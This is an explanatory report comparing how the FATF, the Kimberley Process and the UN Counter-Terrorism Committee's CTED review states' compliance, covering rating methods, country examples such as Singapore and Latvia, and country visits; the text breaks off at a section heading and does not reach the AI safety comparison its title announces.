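# Peer review of states as compliance monitoring: money-laundering rules, conflict diamonds, counter-terrorism duties and what could carry over to AI safety

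## What peer review between states is, and the three systems compared

Peer review between states is a way to check whether a government keeps to an international standard. Officials or experts from other states examine its laws and practice under agreed rules, write up what they find and recommend corrections. Governments use peer review in fields including nuclear safety, taxation, human rights and trade policy.

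Three systems apply peer review, more or less strictly, to crime and security. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the global standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and its members assess one another against them. The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds to keep stones that pay for rebel wars out of trade. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all 15 members of the UN Security Council, oversees states' counter-terrorism duties. Its expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), assess states on its behalf. In all three systems, a limited group of governments drew up the initial rules, which now cover nearly every state or, for diamonds, nearly every state with a serious trade in them.

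The usual definition of peer review between states comes from Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs dozens of such reviews a year. Under this definition, states systematically examine and assess another state's performance to help that state improve its policy and meet agreed standards. Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions* quotes a fuller version, which adds that the examination is non-adversarial and relies heavily on mutual trust.

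*Background paper on peer review in financial integrity matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) lists Pagani's four requirements for peer review: a treaty clause or decision that authorises the review, a standard to measure against, designated reviewers, and a set procedure. The review then tends to have five stages. First, the state describes itself, usually in a questionnaire, and in many systems a team visits. Second, the reviewers evaluate the information collected. Third, they draft a report, which a larger body normally adopts. Fourth, the organisation circulates the result. Fifth, in most systems, someone later checks what has changed.

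Systems that count as peer review can differ greatly in how strict they are. In the review under the UN Convention against Corruption, the state under review has a say over its own report and decides whether outsiders can see the full text. In the OECD's working group on bribery, the report needs the agreement of every member present except the state under review.

Peer review differs from several similar methods. The closest is self-reporting, which forms the first stage of most peer reviews but, on its own, relies entirely on the government's account of its own conduct. In an inspection by an international secretariat, an organisation's employees make the judgement. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses both inspection and peer review: its own inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while states review each other on the safety of their power plants.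 The line between the two is blurry in practice, because secretariats help with nearly every peer review and sometimes draft the report. The main difference is who is responsible for the verdict. In a private audit, a commercial firm examines a company, usually for a fee that the company pays, and the company never audits the auditor in return. Peer review, as Bao and Hall stress, examines the state itself, and its regulators and agencies only indirectly.

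### Peer pressure

Bao and Hall point out that anti-corruption reviews end in a report that nobody has to obey. The reviewers have no authority over the state and cannot fine anyone, so in practice a state that ignores them suffers only some bad publicity. Dimitropoulos (2014), in *Compliance through Collegiality*, sees this lack of compulsion as the method's attraction. Governments can accept it because it respects their sovereignty, using peer pressure and learning instead of sanctions and enforcement. Because the method relies so heavily on peer pressure, it helps to be specific about where that pressure comes from.

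Some of the pressure comes from concern for reputation. A delegation has to explain to colleagues from other countries why a law it promised two years ago still doesn't exist, then meet them again a few months later. Most officials would rather avoid this. But the officials in the room often can't fix the problem themselves. Those from the justice ministry may be embarrassed, while those at the finance ministry, which controls the money but sent nobody, are not.

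Because states take turns reviewing each other, assessors know that others will later assess their own countries, which discourages unreasonable tests. A government that has graded others also has little ground to call grading illegitimate. But reciprocity can make reviewers lenient, since two states with something to hide have a reason to go easy on each other. All of these effects depend on states actually switching roles.

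The rest of the pressure comes from people outside the review meeting. Banks, investors, diamond buyers, journalists and opposition politicians can all act on a finding, and their actions affect the whole government rather than one delegation. They can act only if they learn of the finding, so the rules on publication matter a great deal.

Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, argues that pressure rarely works unless a country comes to see a policy as in its own interest, and that lasting review systems are built on mutual learning and support. This seems a strong objection to any system that relies on embarrassment alone. It has less force against pressure from outsiders, because a country's interests change when a foreign bank starts to query every transfer. The FATF and the Kimberley Process both rely partly on such outside pressure, and to that extent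 they are harsher than the textbook definition of peer review.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Group of Seven large industrial democracies set up the FATF in 1989 as a temporary task force on drug money. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, which its members have revised several times since. The recommendations are not a treaty. The FATF itself still has only about forty members.

Nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF extended its standard beyond the FATF's own members. A state that joins one takes on the same Recommendations and the same kind of evaluation. According to the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, the whole network now includes 205 jurisdictions, each of which has committed itself "at the highest political level" to the Recommendations. (The number exceeds the UN's 193 members because territories with their own financial laws, such as Hong Kong, count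 separately.) In resolution 1617 of 2005, the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement the FATF's standards, but it did not order them to, and the Recommendations remain a political commitment.

Most of those 205 jurisdictions did not help write the original text. This could weaken their compliance, since Bao and Hall cite research suggesting that states comply better with treaties they helped negotiate. The regional bodies partly make up for this by letting late joiners review other countries as well as be reviewed. Any country in the network can put forward experts for an evaluation, including one of a founding member.

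Of the three systems, the FATF's comes closest to peer review in the full sense. In its reviews, called mutual evaluations, a team of trained national experts, supported by the secretariat, assesses a country in a process of up to 18 months, and the members then discuss the draft in the Plenary, their general meeting. The tone, however, is stricter than that of an examination that relies on mutual trust. The FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a strict exercise in which a country counts as compliant only if it can demonstrate its compliance to the other members.

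### The Kimberley Process

The diamond scheme had a broader group of founders. Southern African diamond-producing states met in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000, and importing countries, the diamond industry and campaigning organisations joined the talks that followed. The UN General Assembly backed the effort that December in resolution 55/56, and the Security Council has also endorsed it, as the World Diamond Council's *Kimberley Process* records. Certification began in 2003.

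UN backing gave the scheme standing but no legal powers. Benson acknowledges in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, an account from the industry's side, that the Kimberley Process has no legal authority of its own and that each participant applies the rules through its own legislation. The scheme spread because participants may trade rough diamonds only with other participants, so a country that stays out loses its lawful buyers or suppliers. Once the main producers and trading centres had joined, other countries with a diamond business had little choice but to join too.

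The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) has 60 entries. One is the European Union, which represents its 27 members, so the scheme covers 86 states. They include states that mine diamonds, such as Botswana, Angola and Russia, and trading centres such as the United Arab Emirates and Israel.

The participants agreed on a peer review system at their 2003 Plenary in Sun City, within a year of the launch, and revised it in 2006 and 2019. It combines annual reports with review visits, and adds special review missions where there are credible signs of non-compliance. Government experts carry out the reviews with people from the diamond industry and civil society, although only governments can vote on the scheme's decisions. The industry and civil society members may know things that officials don't, but they are not peers in the strict sense, because they are never reviewed as states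 are.

Peer reviewers can find only the faults that their standard defines. The Kimberley standard defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as those that rebel movements or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. It excludes violence by a government's own forces, even when that violence is closely tied to the mines. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the Plenary held in New Delhi in late November and early December 2026 again ended without agreement to widen the definition.

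### The Counter-Terrorism Committee and CTED

The counter-terrorism rules bound every UN member at once, without any state having to sign or ratify them. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the fifteen-member Security Council adopted resolution 1373 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the resolution requires states to make terrorist acts a crime, suppress the financing of terrorism, stop terrorists from crossing borders and prosecute those involved.

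The same resolution created the Counter-Terrorism Committee and called on states to report to it. The Council added CTED in 2004 to give the diplomats on the Committee expert help. The Global Observatory's *CTED’s Mandate Renewal* (2025) calls CTED's position in the UN system unusual because it is a special political mission, a type of body with a temporary mandate, yet it is based at headquarters in New York and deals with a single subject. The Council has to keep renewing the mandate, and last did so on 29 December 2025, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2810 and extended the mandate to 5 January 2029 with the tasks unchanged. Members disagreed only about the length. The United States, which drafted the text, wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other fourteen members favoured the customary four years, according to Security Council Report.

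CTED's work is only partly peer review. Permanent UN staff carry out the assessments for a political committee and follow its policy guidance. The peers are the fifteen governments on that Committee. Five are permanent members and ten serve two-year terms, so at any given time most states are subject to assessment without having a seat. A government that CTED assesses this year has no reason to expect that it will assess anyone next year, so the restraint and sense of fairness that come from taking turns are mostly missing. But Resolution 2810 stresses neutral, expert assessment, as AKP's *UN Security Council renews mandate of counter-terrorism body* (2025) notes, and permanent staff can apply the same standard to many countries without worrying about whose turn is next.

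Coverage is also narrower in practice than on paper. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments* records 205 visits to 119 states up to September 2024, all with the host government's approval. The other 74 of the UN's 193 members had never received a visit.

### The systems side by side

Across the three systems, the consequences of failing a standard are milder where the standard is more legally binding. CTED monitors binding obligations, but it has no penalty of its own and sends its written assessment only to the state concerned, so banks and newspapers have nothing to react to. The FATF's standards are not legally binding, but it publishes its reports with ratings and can issue a public warning about a country that makes too little progress. The Kimberley Process largely keeps its review reports private, as Benson acknowledges, and it can do so because its participants control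 access to the market.

| | FATF | Kimberley Process | CTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Non-binding Recommendations; political commitment by each jurisdiction; Security Council urges all states to comply | Political agreement that each participant carries out in its own law; UN endorsement | Security Council resolution 1373, binding on all UN members, and later resolutions |
| **States covered** | 205 jurisdictions, through the FATF and nine regional bodies | 60 participants, representing 86 states | All 193 UN members; visits to 119 by September 2024 |
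| **Reviewer** | National experts from other countries, with secretariat support | Mixed teams from governments, industry and civil society | Permanent expert staff |
| **Ratings** | Yes, for both technical compliance and effectiveness | None; written recommendations | None made public |
| **Who adopts the report** | The Plenary; the assessed country has no vote | The visiting team writes it; the monitoring working group receives it, and the Plenary decides on any action by consensus | The Counter-Terrorism Committee, for visit reports |
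| **Publication** | Full report and ratings online | Circulated among participants and observers; rarely public | Desk assessment goes only to the state; some visit reports shared on a UN platform |
| **Consequence** | Follow-up reporting; for serious deficiencies, the public grey list | Follow-up visits; at worst, suspension from the diamond trade | Recommendations, continued dialogue and technical assistance |

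## Deciding what to rate: laws on paper and results in practice

A state can pass all the laws a standard requires and do little to apply them. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether to examine the laws, their results or both. The FATF examines both and grades them separately. The Kimberley Process gives no grades, and CTED publishes none.

The FATF's assessors follow a long manual called the methodology. The FATF adopted the current version in 2022 and last amended it in October 2026, according to its *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. A full report contains 51 ratings: 40 for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness, one for each Immediate Outcome.

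Each country must demonstrate its own compliance, so missing evidence counts against it. Under the FATF (2022) methodology, assessors who receive no evidence of results can only conclude that the system is ineffective. Weak statistics can therefore lower a country's grade even where its police and regulators do good work.

### Rating the laws

The methodology splits each Recommendation into numbered criteria, each of them something specific that a country's laws or institutions must contain. Recommendation 1, on risk, has separate criteria for identifying the country's money-laundering risks, for naming an authority to coordinate that work and for keeping the results up to date. Assessors decide whether the country meets, mostly meets, partly meets or does not meet each criterion. They then judge how serious the remaining shortcomings are for the Recommendation as a whole. A country with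 no shortcomings is compliant. Minor shortcomings make it largely compliant, moderate ones partially compliant and major ones non-compliant. (Assessors can also mark a Recommendation as not applicable, if the country's structure or legal system leaves it nothing to apply to.)

Assessors count only measures in force by the end of their visit. They give no credit for a bill before parliament, however likely it is to pass. They also give no credit for voluntary industry codes or non-binding guidance, though they may consider these when they judge effectiveness.

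Singapore's treatment of company ownership shows how assessors get from criteria to a rating. Recommendation 24 aims to stop criminals from hiding behind companies, so authorities must be able to find out quickly who a company's beneficial owner is, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The FATF assessed Singapore together with the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), one of the nine regional bodies. As FATF-APG's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) recounts, the country was partially compliant in 2016, fixed most of the faults and rose to largely compliant in 2019. The FATF then added new requirements, so the assessors examined the Recommendation again. (In the current round they re-examine a Recommendation only if the country's rules or the FATF's standard have changed. Otherwise the old rating carries over.)

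Singapore met or nearly met some criteria. The company registrar's website explains how to set up each type of company, as criterion 24.2 requires. The assessors found one minor gap under criterion 24.4, on basic company information, because limited liability partnerships do not have to give the registrar a copy of their partnership agreement.

The assessors found worse problems elsewhere:

- **Criterion 24.3, on risk.** A foreign company can hold a bank account or property in Singapore without registering there. Singapore's own risk assessment put the money-laundering risk from such companies at high, but the government added no further safeguards. The test for who must register is more than 50 years old and takes no account of money laundering.
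- **Criterion 24.6, on beneficial owners.** Companies must keep a register of the people and firms that control them, but no rule specifically requires them to verify all the entries.
- **Criterion 24.8, on the quality of the information.** Companies copy these unverified entries into a central register. If an unregistered foreign company controls a Singaporean one, the foreign company does not have to tell the register who its own owners are.

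The assessors chose a rating of partially compliant. In their conclusion, they singled out the exemption for unregistered foreign companies, which Singapore had not based on any analysis of risk. Singapore is an international hub for setting up companies and managing wealth, so the exemption is a more serious flaw there than it might be in a country where few foreigners do business. The assessors describe their findings on these criteria but do not rate each one separately, so a reader can see the reasons and the final rating but not every step in between.

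### Rating results

The FATF defines effectiveness as "the extent to which the defined outcomes are achieved". The ultimate aim is to protect the financial system and the wider economy from money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Assessors rate 11 Immediate Outcomes, which contribute to three broader goals, rather than rating that aim directly.

| Broader goal | Immediate Outcomes |
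|---|---|
| Policy and cooperation reduce the risks | 1. Understanding risks and coordinating policy; 2. International cooperation |
| Illicit money stays out of the economy, or businesses detect and report it | 3. Supervision and safeguards in financial and virtual asset firms; 4. The same for non-financial businesses such as casinos, lawyers and estate agents; 5. Transparent ownership of companies and trusts |
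| Authorities detect threats, punish offenders and take their money | 6. Use of financial intelligence; 7. Money-laundering investigations, prosecutions and penalties; 8. Confiscation; 9. Terrorist-financing investigations, prosecutions and penalties; 10. Keeping funds from terrorists; 11. Keeping funds from those who spread weapons of mass destruction |

For each outcome, the methodology describes what an effective system looks like and lists the questions assessors must answer, called core issues. It also gives optional examples of data to look for and factors that might explain a poor result. Assessors then form an overall view of how far the country achieves the outcome and choose one of four ratings.

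| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Outcome achieved | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all, or negligibly | Fundamental |

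Penalties show how the two assessments differ. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the law offers a wide enough range of penalties to fit both small and serious breaches. For effectiveness, they consider whether the penalties that authorities actually impose deter anyone. Belgium is compliant with Recommendation 35, on sanctions. Yet its financial supervisors seldom use administrative penalties and hardly ever publish the names of those penalised, which considerably weakens the penalties' deterrent effect, according to the FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

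FATF-APG rated Singapore's effectiveness as moderate on Immediate Outcome 7, which covers how well a country investigates, prosecutes and punishes money laundering. A moderate rating means that the country needs major improvements. Singapore received it even though its law on the offence is fully compliant and its agencies conducted 11,189 money-laundering investigations between 2020 and 2024.

The assessors' first concern was which cases Singapore's authorities pursued. Victims' complaints, mostly about online fraud, led to 82% of the investigations, and financial intelligence led to only 2%. Most of the fraud cases targeted "money mules", people who let criminals use their bank accounts, while the organisers stayed abroad. In five years the authorities opened just 34 investigations linked to tax crime and 100 linked to corruption. About 93% of investigations concerned crimes that the authorities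 classed as domestic, although the country's own risk assessment highlights the risk of laundering money from crimes committed abroad.

Prosecutors charged 682 people and won 479 convictions, but they prosecuted few companies or professional intermediaries. They also favoured cases likely to end in a guilty plea, and penalties were low.

The assessors found that Singapore's investigators handle complex cases well. In one case, an 18-month covert operation led to the 2023 arrest of ten people linked to foreign organised crime, who had brought billions of dollars from illegal online gambling into the country. Singapore had also created new offences aimed at money mules, but it was too early to judge their effect.

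The assessors acknowledge that fraud is Singapore's greatest money-laundering risk, so the country's focus on fraud is arguably what a risk-based system should produce. But the assessors argued that thousands of small cases took up staff who could have pursued large ones. Staffing figures support their argument, as Singapore had added one prosecutor since 2016 while investigations had risen fourfold. The methodology does not specify how to weigh a large case against many small ones, however, and another team could perhaps have defended a rating of "substantial".

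### Why no formula adds up the parts

The FATF tells assessors that the criteria are not equally important and that the number a country meets does not always indicate its overall compliance. Assessors have to weigh each shortcoming by how much it matters in that country.

Before the visit, the assessors start building a picture of the country's risks: which crimes produce money there, how much business crosses borders and how much people rely on cash. They class each part of the financial and non-financial sectors as highly, moderately or less important. They start from the government's own risk assessment but do not have to accept it. If they and the government can't agree, they explain the difference in the report and use their own view.

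These weights can change a rating a great deal. A single fault can justify a rating of non-compliant even if the country meets other criteria, while a gap that affects a rarely used kind of finance may matter little. One fault can also lower several ratings. A country that leaves a type of business out of its money-laundering laws, for instance, may fall short on every Recommendation that applies to that business.

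The FATF judges all countries by the same standard, whatever their circumstances. Corruption or weak courts may explain why a country does badly, and assessors should say so, but the FATF does not accept these as an excuse.

Assessors have even more freedom when they rate effectiveness. The FATF warns them not to treat the core issues as a checklist or base a rating on the number of problems they find. It also urges them to be careful when comparing countries' data, and notes that a high level of activity does not always bring a country closer to the outcome.

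The drawback is that outsiders may struggle to see why assessors chose a particular rating. The *Mutual Evaluation Report of Latvia* (2026) by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, contains an example. The assessors found both minor and moderate shortcomings under Recommendation 25, on trusts, and rated Latvia partially compliant, even though Latvian law does not allow anyone to create a trust and the country has little exposure to foreign ones. They also found minor and moderate shortcomings under Recommendation 26, on the supervision of financial institutions, but rated Latvia largely compliant, which the methodology reserves for countries with only minor shortcomings. The moderate shortcoming was that nobody had officially assessed Latvia against the international principles for financial supervisors. The assessors may have thought this mattered little to supervision as a whole,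 which would make the rating reasonable, but their two-sentence conclusion does not explain the choice.

Latvia's trust rules also show how far the two kinds of rating can diverge. Despite gaps in those rules, the country received the top rating, high, for Immediate Outcome 5, which covers the ownership of companies and trusts (FATF, 2026). The gaps probably did little harm in practice, because no trusts had been entered in Latvia's ownership register when MONEYVAL assessed the country.

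### Why the FATF began to rate effectiveness

In 2012 the FATF decided to assess effectiveness as well as technical compliance, according to *I Know it When I See it*, a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. The FATF's 2013 methodology put the decision into practice. The FATF explains in a leaflet on its evaluations that most countries now have the necessary rules and tools, but they have to use them to get real results. Once nearly every country has a law against money laundering, checking for the law reveals little about which countries enforce it. The FATF also wanted the ratings to expose systemic weaknesses and help governments decide what to fix first.

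The 2022 methodology kept both sets of ratings but put more emphasis on each country's main risks. The FATF wanted governments and assessors to concentrate on these, not just on lower-risk areas where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions. The criticism of Singapore's many money-mule cases follows from this change.

The FATF also split its rating of supervision in two. Under the 2013 methodology, a single outcome covered the supervisors of banks and those of lawyers, accountants and casinos. According to RUSI's commentary, the United Kingdom therefore got one moderate rating for all its supervisors in 2018, although its financial and gambling regulators came out fairly well and the professional bodies that oversee lawyers and accountants were uneven. The 2022 methodology puts financial and virtual asset firms under Immediate Outcome 3 and non-financial businesses under Immediate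 Outcome 4. Each outcome now also covers the safeguards that businesses themselves apply, which used to have their own outcome, so the total number of outcomes remains 11.

Early results suggest the split was worthwhile. By late May 2026, the FATF had listed evaluations of seven countries under the new methodology. Every country except Belgium was rated substantial for the financial sector, and every country except Singapore was rated moderate for non-financial businesses. A combined rating would have hidden most of the gap between the two sectors.

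Two further changes affect what happens after the rating. Assessors now list their most important recommendations as Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each outcome, and word them so that others can measure progress. The FATF also shortened the cycle to six years, from an average of ten in earlier rounds.

The FATF started using the new methodology in 2024, but each regional body switches only when it finishes its previous round. So for now, two neighbouring countries can have ratings from different methodologies, in which case their ratings for Immediate Outcome 3 do not measure the same thing.

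### The Kimberley Process and CTED: findings without public grades

The Kimberley Process checks participants against a short list of minimum requirements. Merket and Weenink (2023), in *From laggard to leader?*, a study of Zimbabwe's diamond industry, summarise them. Each participant must:

- run internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its imports and exports
- name an importing and an exporting authority, and enforce the scheme through laws with proportionate and dissuasive penalties
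- trade rough diamonds only with other participants, in tamper-resistant containers that carry a Kimberley certificate
- take part in the peer reviews and share production and trade data

Some of these requirements are easy to verify, such as whether a container has a certificate. Internal controls are harder to verify because the requirement concerns what they are designed to do. A government can have a sensible-looking system of licences and checkpoints while smugglers go around it. Merket and Weenink report that civil society, industry and governments have criticised the scheme in general, and that critics have singled out weak internal controls and large loopholes in the peer review system.

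Because the scheme does not grade countries, its members, who decide by consensus, avoid a dispute over every rating. But they also have no simple way to record that a country has gone from poor to fair, or to show that one country's controls are much weaker than another's.

CTED measures states against Security Council resolutions, which are less uniform than a list of criteria. Even resolution 1373 is only partly binding. It orders states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, but only "calls upon" them to exchange information and join the relevant treaties. It also does not define terrorism, so two states can carry out the same duty with laws that cover quite different conduct. These differences would make a common grade hard to defend.

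CTED's experts look at both law and practice. They describe what a state has done, identify gaps, recommend corrections and note where the state needs technical assistance. A government has less to lose by admitting a weakness if doing so won't lower a public score and may bring help. But people outside the process cannot compare states or see whether one has improved. They can use the FATF's ratings for terrorist financing, but those do not cover border control or the prosecution of attacks.

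### Consistency against relevance

Checking laws gives fairly consistent results. Two lawyers who read the same statute will usually agree on whether it makes banks keep records for five years, even if they disagree about how much a gap matters. But a government can pass this test whether or not its laws work well in practice. Belgium's laws largely match the FATF's Recommendations, but its effectiveness is only moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes, and the FATF points to a persistent lack of resources for fighting money laundering. Malaysia and Singapore are both fully compliant on the money-laundering offence but only moderately effective on investigations and prosecutions. The APG (2025) notes that Malaysia has trouble turning investigations into prosecutions and convictions, and its summary identifies no fault in the offence itself.

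Effectiveness ratings come closer to measuring what the standard is meant to achieve, but they depend more on the assessors' opinion, which is where any bias towards powerful states could most easily enter. RUSI's commentary calls effectiveness a "somewhat vague and nebulous concept" and argues that a country could earn a high rating without preventing much money laundering, or prevent a good deal of it without doing what the FATF looks for. This objection has force because most Immediate Outcomes describe what authorities and businesses do, such as supervising, reporting and prosecuting, and none measures how much dirty money still gets through. Effectiveness ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of results, though better evidence than the laws alone.

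The assessors' opinion matters most when they choose between a moderate and a substantial rating. Of the 77 effectiveness ratings in the seven evaluations published by late May 2026, 71 were moderate or substantial, six were high and none was low. A moderate rating means the country needs "major" improvements and a substantial rating means it needs "moderate" ones, but the methodology gives no numerical threshold for either. The choice matters to governments because assessors can attach Key Recommended Actions to an outcome only if they rate it moderate or low.

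## Getting access: from written self-reports to country visits

The government under review holds most of the information that reviewers need. UN counter-terrorism monitors at first relied almost entirely on governments' written reports about themselves. They later added country visits and outside sources because the reports left too much unclear.

### Written reports and their limits

The Counter-Terrorism Committee read the reports that resolution 1373 called for, and then asked for more. By the end of 2004, according to the record of a UN Security Council meeting, it had received 551 reports, all but nine of them from states. A first report came from 191 states, a second from 160, a third from 119 and a fourth from 72. The numbers probably fell partly because the later rounds had started more recently, but governments were also tiring of the paperwork. In 2005 the Committee decided to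 put less effort into collecting reports, partly to relieve "reporting fatigue", as the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Letter dated 18 December 2006* (2006) explains.

A written report also shows only how a government understands its duties. The Committee admitted in January 2004 that the resolution was running into "serious problems", according to UN News' *Implementing anti-terrorism resolution hits obstacles, Security Council panel says* (2004). Some governments argued that a law against money laundering was enough to stop the financing of terrorism. The Committee disagreed, because terrorists' money, unlike the proceeds of crime, can come from a lawful source. A government that believed such a law was enough could have reported full compliance in good faith.

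The Committee was also poorly equipped to question the reports it read. It relied on experts on short-term contracts, some of whom worked for more than a year without medical benefits, and it could not work out its own costs. CTED's staff took over this work in 2005.

### Visits and desk assessments

Under the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Framework Document for CTC Visits to States* (2005), the new staff would use visits to check that they had understood a state's reports and laws correctly and to judge how well its measures worked. They would also consider what the state could manage with its own resources and where it needed outside help. Visits were to cover anti-terrorism laws, terrorist and criminal assets, law enforcement, international cooperation and border control.

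CTED could not visit every state, so from 2006 it also wrote a desk assessment of each one. This moved the drafting from governments to the reviewers. The UN document *Counter-Terrorism Committee’s Updated Working Methods* (2006) required CTED to use a variety of sources and to reference all of them. Its examples were the state's reports, government websites, contacts with the state's diplomats, and information from international organisations and other Security Council bodies. Nearly all of these sources are official, so a desk assessment could expose a contradiction between what a government told the UN and what it told another organisation, but was less likely to reveal something that no official had written down.

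The desk assessments took longer than CTED had planned. It committed to completing assessments of 130 states in the second half of 2006. By December, the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee had received 42, and CTED had prepared another 46 but not presented them. The total was still 114 at the end of 2019, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Letter dated 5 February 2020* (2020).

In 2020 the Committee adopted a new framework for visits. The 2005 version covered only resolution 1373, while the new one covers six resolutions, including later ones on incitement, foreign terrorist fighters and links with organised crime. But the visits have not become longer. The ten that CTED made in 2006 lasted between five and eight days. Its first visit to Hungary, in June 2025, lasted three days and led to 72 recommendations on subjects from aviation security to human rights (UN Counter-Terrorism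 Committee, *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee’s assessment visit report public*, 2026). A team can cover that many subjects in three days only if it has already done most of the work from documents.

The pandemic led CTED to plan visits that it could conduct partly from New York. The Committee had approved visits to 33 states in February 2020, but CTED completed only two, to Equatorial Guinea and Qatar, before travel stopped. CTED's *Conducting hybrid assessment visits to some Member States pro tempore* (2021) describes a substitute in which CTED would send the government a questionnaire and hold online meetings for up to five days or more. A team would travel later to verify what remained uncertain, for instance at an airport, border post or prison.

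CTED held the online part of its hybrid visits with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Lithuania and Malaysia in March and April 2021, and with Canada and Estonia in May. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *CTED conducts hybrid assessment visits on behalf of the CTC* (2021) reports that the meetings kept up the dialogue and produced new information about what states had done. But they could not replace visiting the border in person, and CTED had ruled out treating them as a precedent. It resumed ordinary visits in April 2022, beginning with Bulgaria.

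### A CTED visit, step by step

The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee outlines the present procedure as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | The Committee decides which states to visit | Annual list |
| **Consent** | CTED asks the state's mission to the UN for consent and invites other organisations to take part | None given |
| **Visit** | The team meets senior and technical officials, travels to sites and presents its main findings at a closing session | None given |
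| **Preliminary findings** | The team sends the Committee its first assessment and recommendations | Two weeks after the visit |
| **Draft report** | CTED sends the state a full draft | 45 days after the visit |
| **State's comments** | The government reviews the draft and responds | 30 days |
| **CTED's review** | CTED considers the comments and submits the report to the Committee, which may amend it before adoption | 15 days |
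| **Follow-up** | The state explains what it has done about the recommendations; the Committee may also request an oral briefing | Nine months after the state receives the final report; 15 months for the briefing |

CTED's visit to Tajikistan in February 2026 is an example of the third stage. It lasted five days and followed up a 2017 visit. Four CTED experts went with specialists from seven other bodies, including Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They discussed subjects such as criminal law, terrorist financing and border management, visited Dushanbe airport and met separately with civil society organisations, according to the FATF-style regional body for Eurasia (EAG, 2026).

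If everyone keeps to the deadlines, the report reaches the Committee about three months after the team leaves. Under CTED's *Updated guidelines for enhancing the Committee’s post-visit follow-up* (2018), a state can ask for up to 30 extra days to comment. If it does not respond, the Committee may adopt the report anyway.

Governments now have more time to act on the recommendations. The 2005 framework gave them 90 days to report back. The 2018 guidelines allowed six months, and the current procedure allows nine. The longer period is more realistic, since few parliaments can pass a law in 90 days, but it also means a year or more can pass between the visit and the first account of any change.

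Reports can take much longer than the timetable suggests. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, a former CTED official who took part in many visits, writes in The Global Observatory that CTED sometimes finalises reports long after a visit, "if ever". A late report is less useful to the agencies meant to help the state fix its problems, because the laws and the threat may have changed by then.

### Who has had a visit

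By June 2026, CTED had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, counting 11 online parts of hybrid visits. About 15 of these visits came after September 2024, but only about three were to states CTED had not visited before. The totals do not show which of the roughly 70 UN members still without a visit refused one and which the Committee never asked.

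CTED has no fixed cycle for country visits. Its team returned to Japan in February 2026, 13 years after the previous visit (UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up visit to Japan*, 2026), and to Jamaica that June, after nine years. At the recent pace, visiting each of the 193 UN member states once would take more than 20 years.

CTED tries to use its visits where they matter most. At the start of each year it proposes a list of states to visit to the Committee, and states can also ask for a visit. Some visits cover only a few subjects or a single urgent problem. In 2006 CTED went to Paraguay to press the government to criminalize terrorism and its financing, and Paraguay later reported that a bill had gone to its Chamber of Deputies. This flexibility saves time, but it makes the choice of states a political decision by the Committee's fifteen member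 governments, and a state left off the list can avoid a visit without having to refuse one.

### How the FATF and the Kimberley Process get in

A government consents to FATF evaluations when it joins the FATF or a regional body, and is then evaluated on a six-year cycle. The FATF publishes the expected dates well ahead, with large and small states on the same list. It scheduled the visit to the United States for February 2026 and the visit to China for June 2026.

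Each FATF evaluation combines the methods that the UN adopted one by one. The country first sends written material about its laws. FATF procedures require the assessors to review those laws, study the country's risks and gather information on how well it cooperates with others before they travel. They then spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, several times as long as a typical CTED team, while covering a narrower range of subjects. For Latvia, a Council of Europe timetable set the written submission for April 2024, the visit for that November and the members' discussion for June 2025.

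Visits can still be delayed, and the same timetable gives no dates for Ukraine, which is at war. FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar* has listed the Maldives and Niue, last evaluated in 2011 and 2012, without a date for the next visit. But a missing date on a public calendar is easy to notice, whereas CTED's system has no date by which a visit becomes overdue.

Participants in the Kimberley Process should receive a routine review visit about every five years, but a team goes only when the government invites it. Zimbabwe had a visit in 2012 and the next in 2022. Mining Zimbabwe's *Diamond sector commends KP review process* attributes the gap to Covid-19, which can explain only part of it, because a visit five years after 2012 would have been due in 2017, well before the pandemic. The delay did not stop the other participants from electing Zimbabwe vice chair in 2021, when its review was already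 about four years late.

When the team did arrive, it followed the diamonds from the mines to the state marketing company and the airport. The head of the state diamond company said afterwards that the industry had "put up a good show". He meant that it was well managed, but his remark is also a reminder that the host of any visit by invitation has plenty of time to prepare.

Even a special review mission, such as the one to Zimbabwe in 2009, needs the government's permission to enter the country. But refusing such a mission is much more serious than failing to send a routine invitation, because the other participants already have reason for concern and can suspend the country.

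### What consent costs

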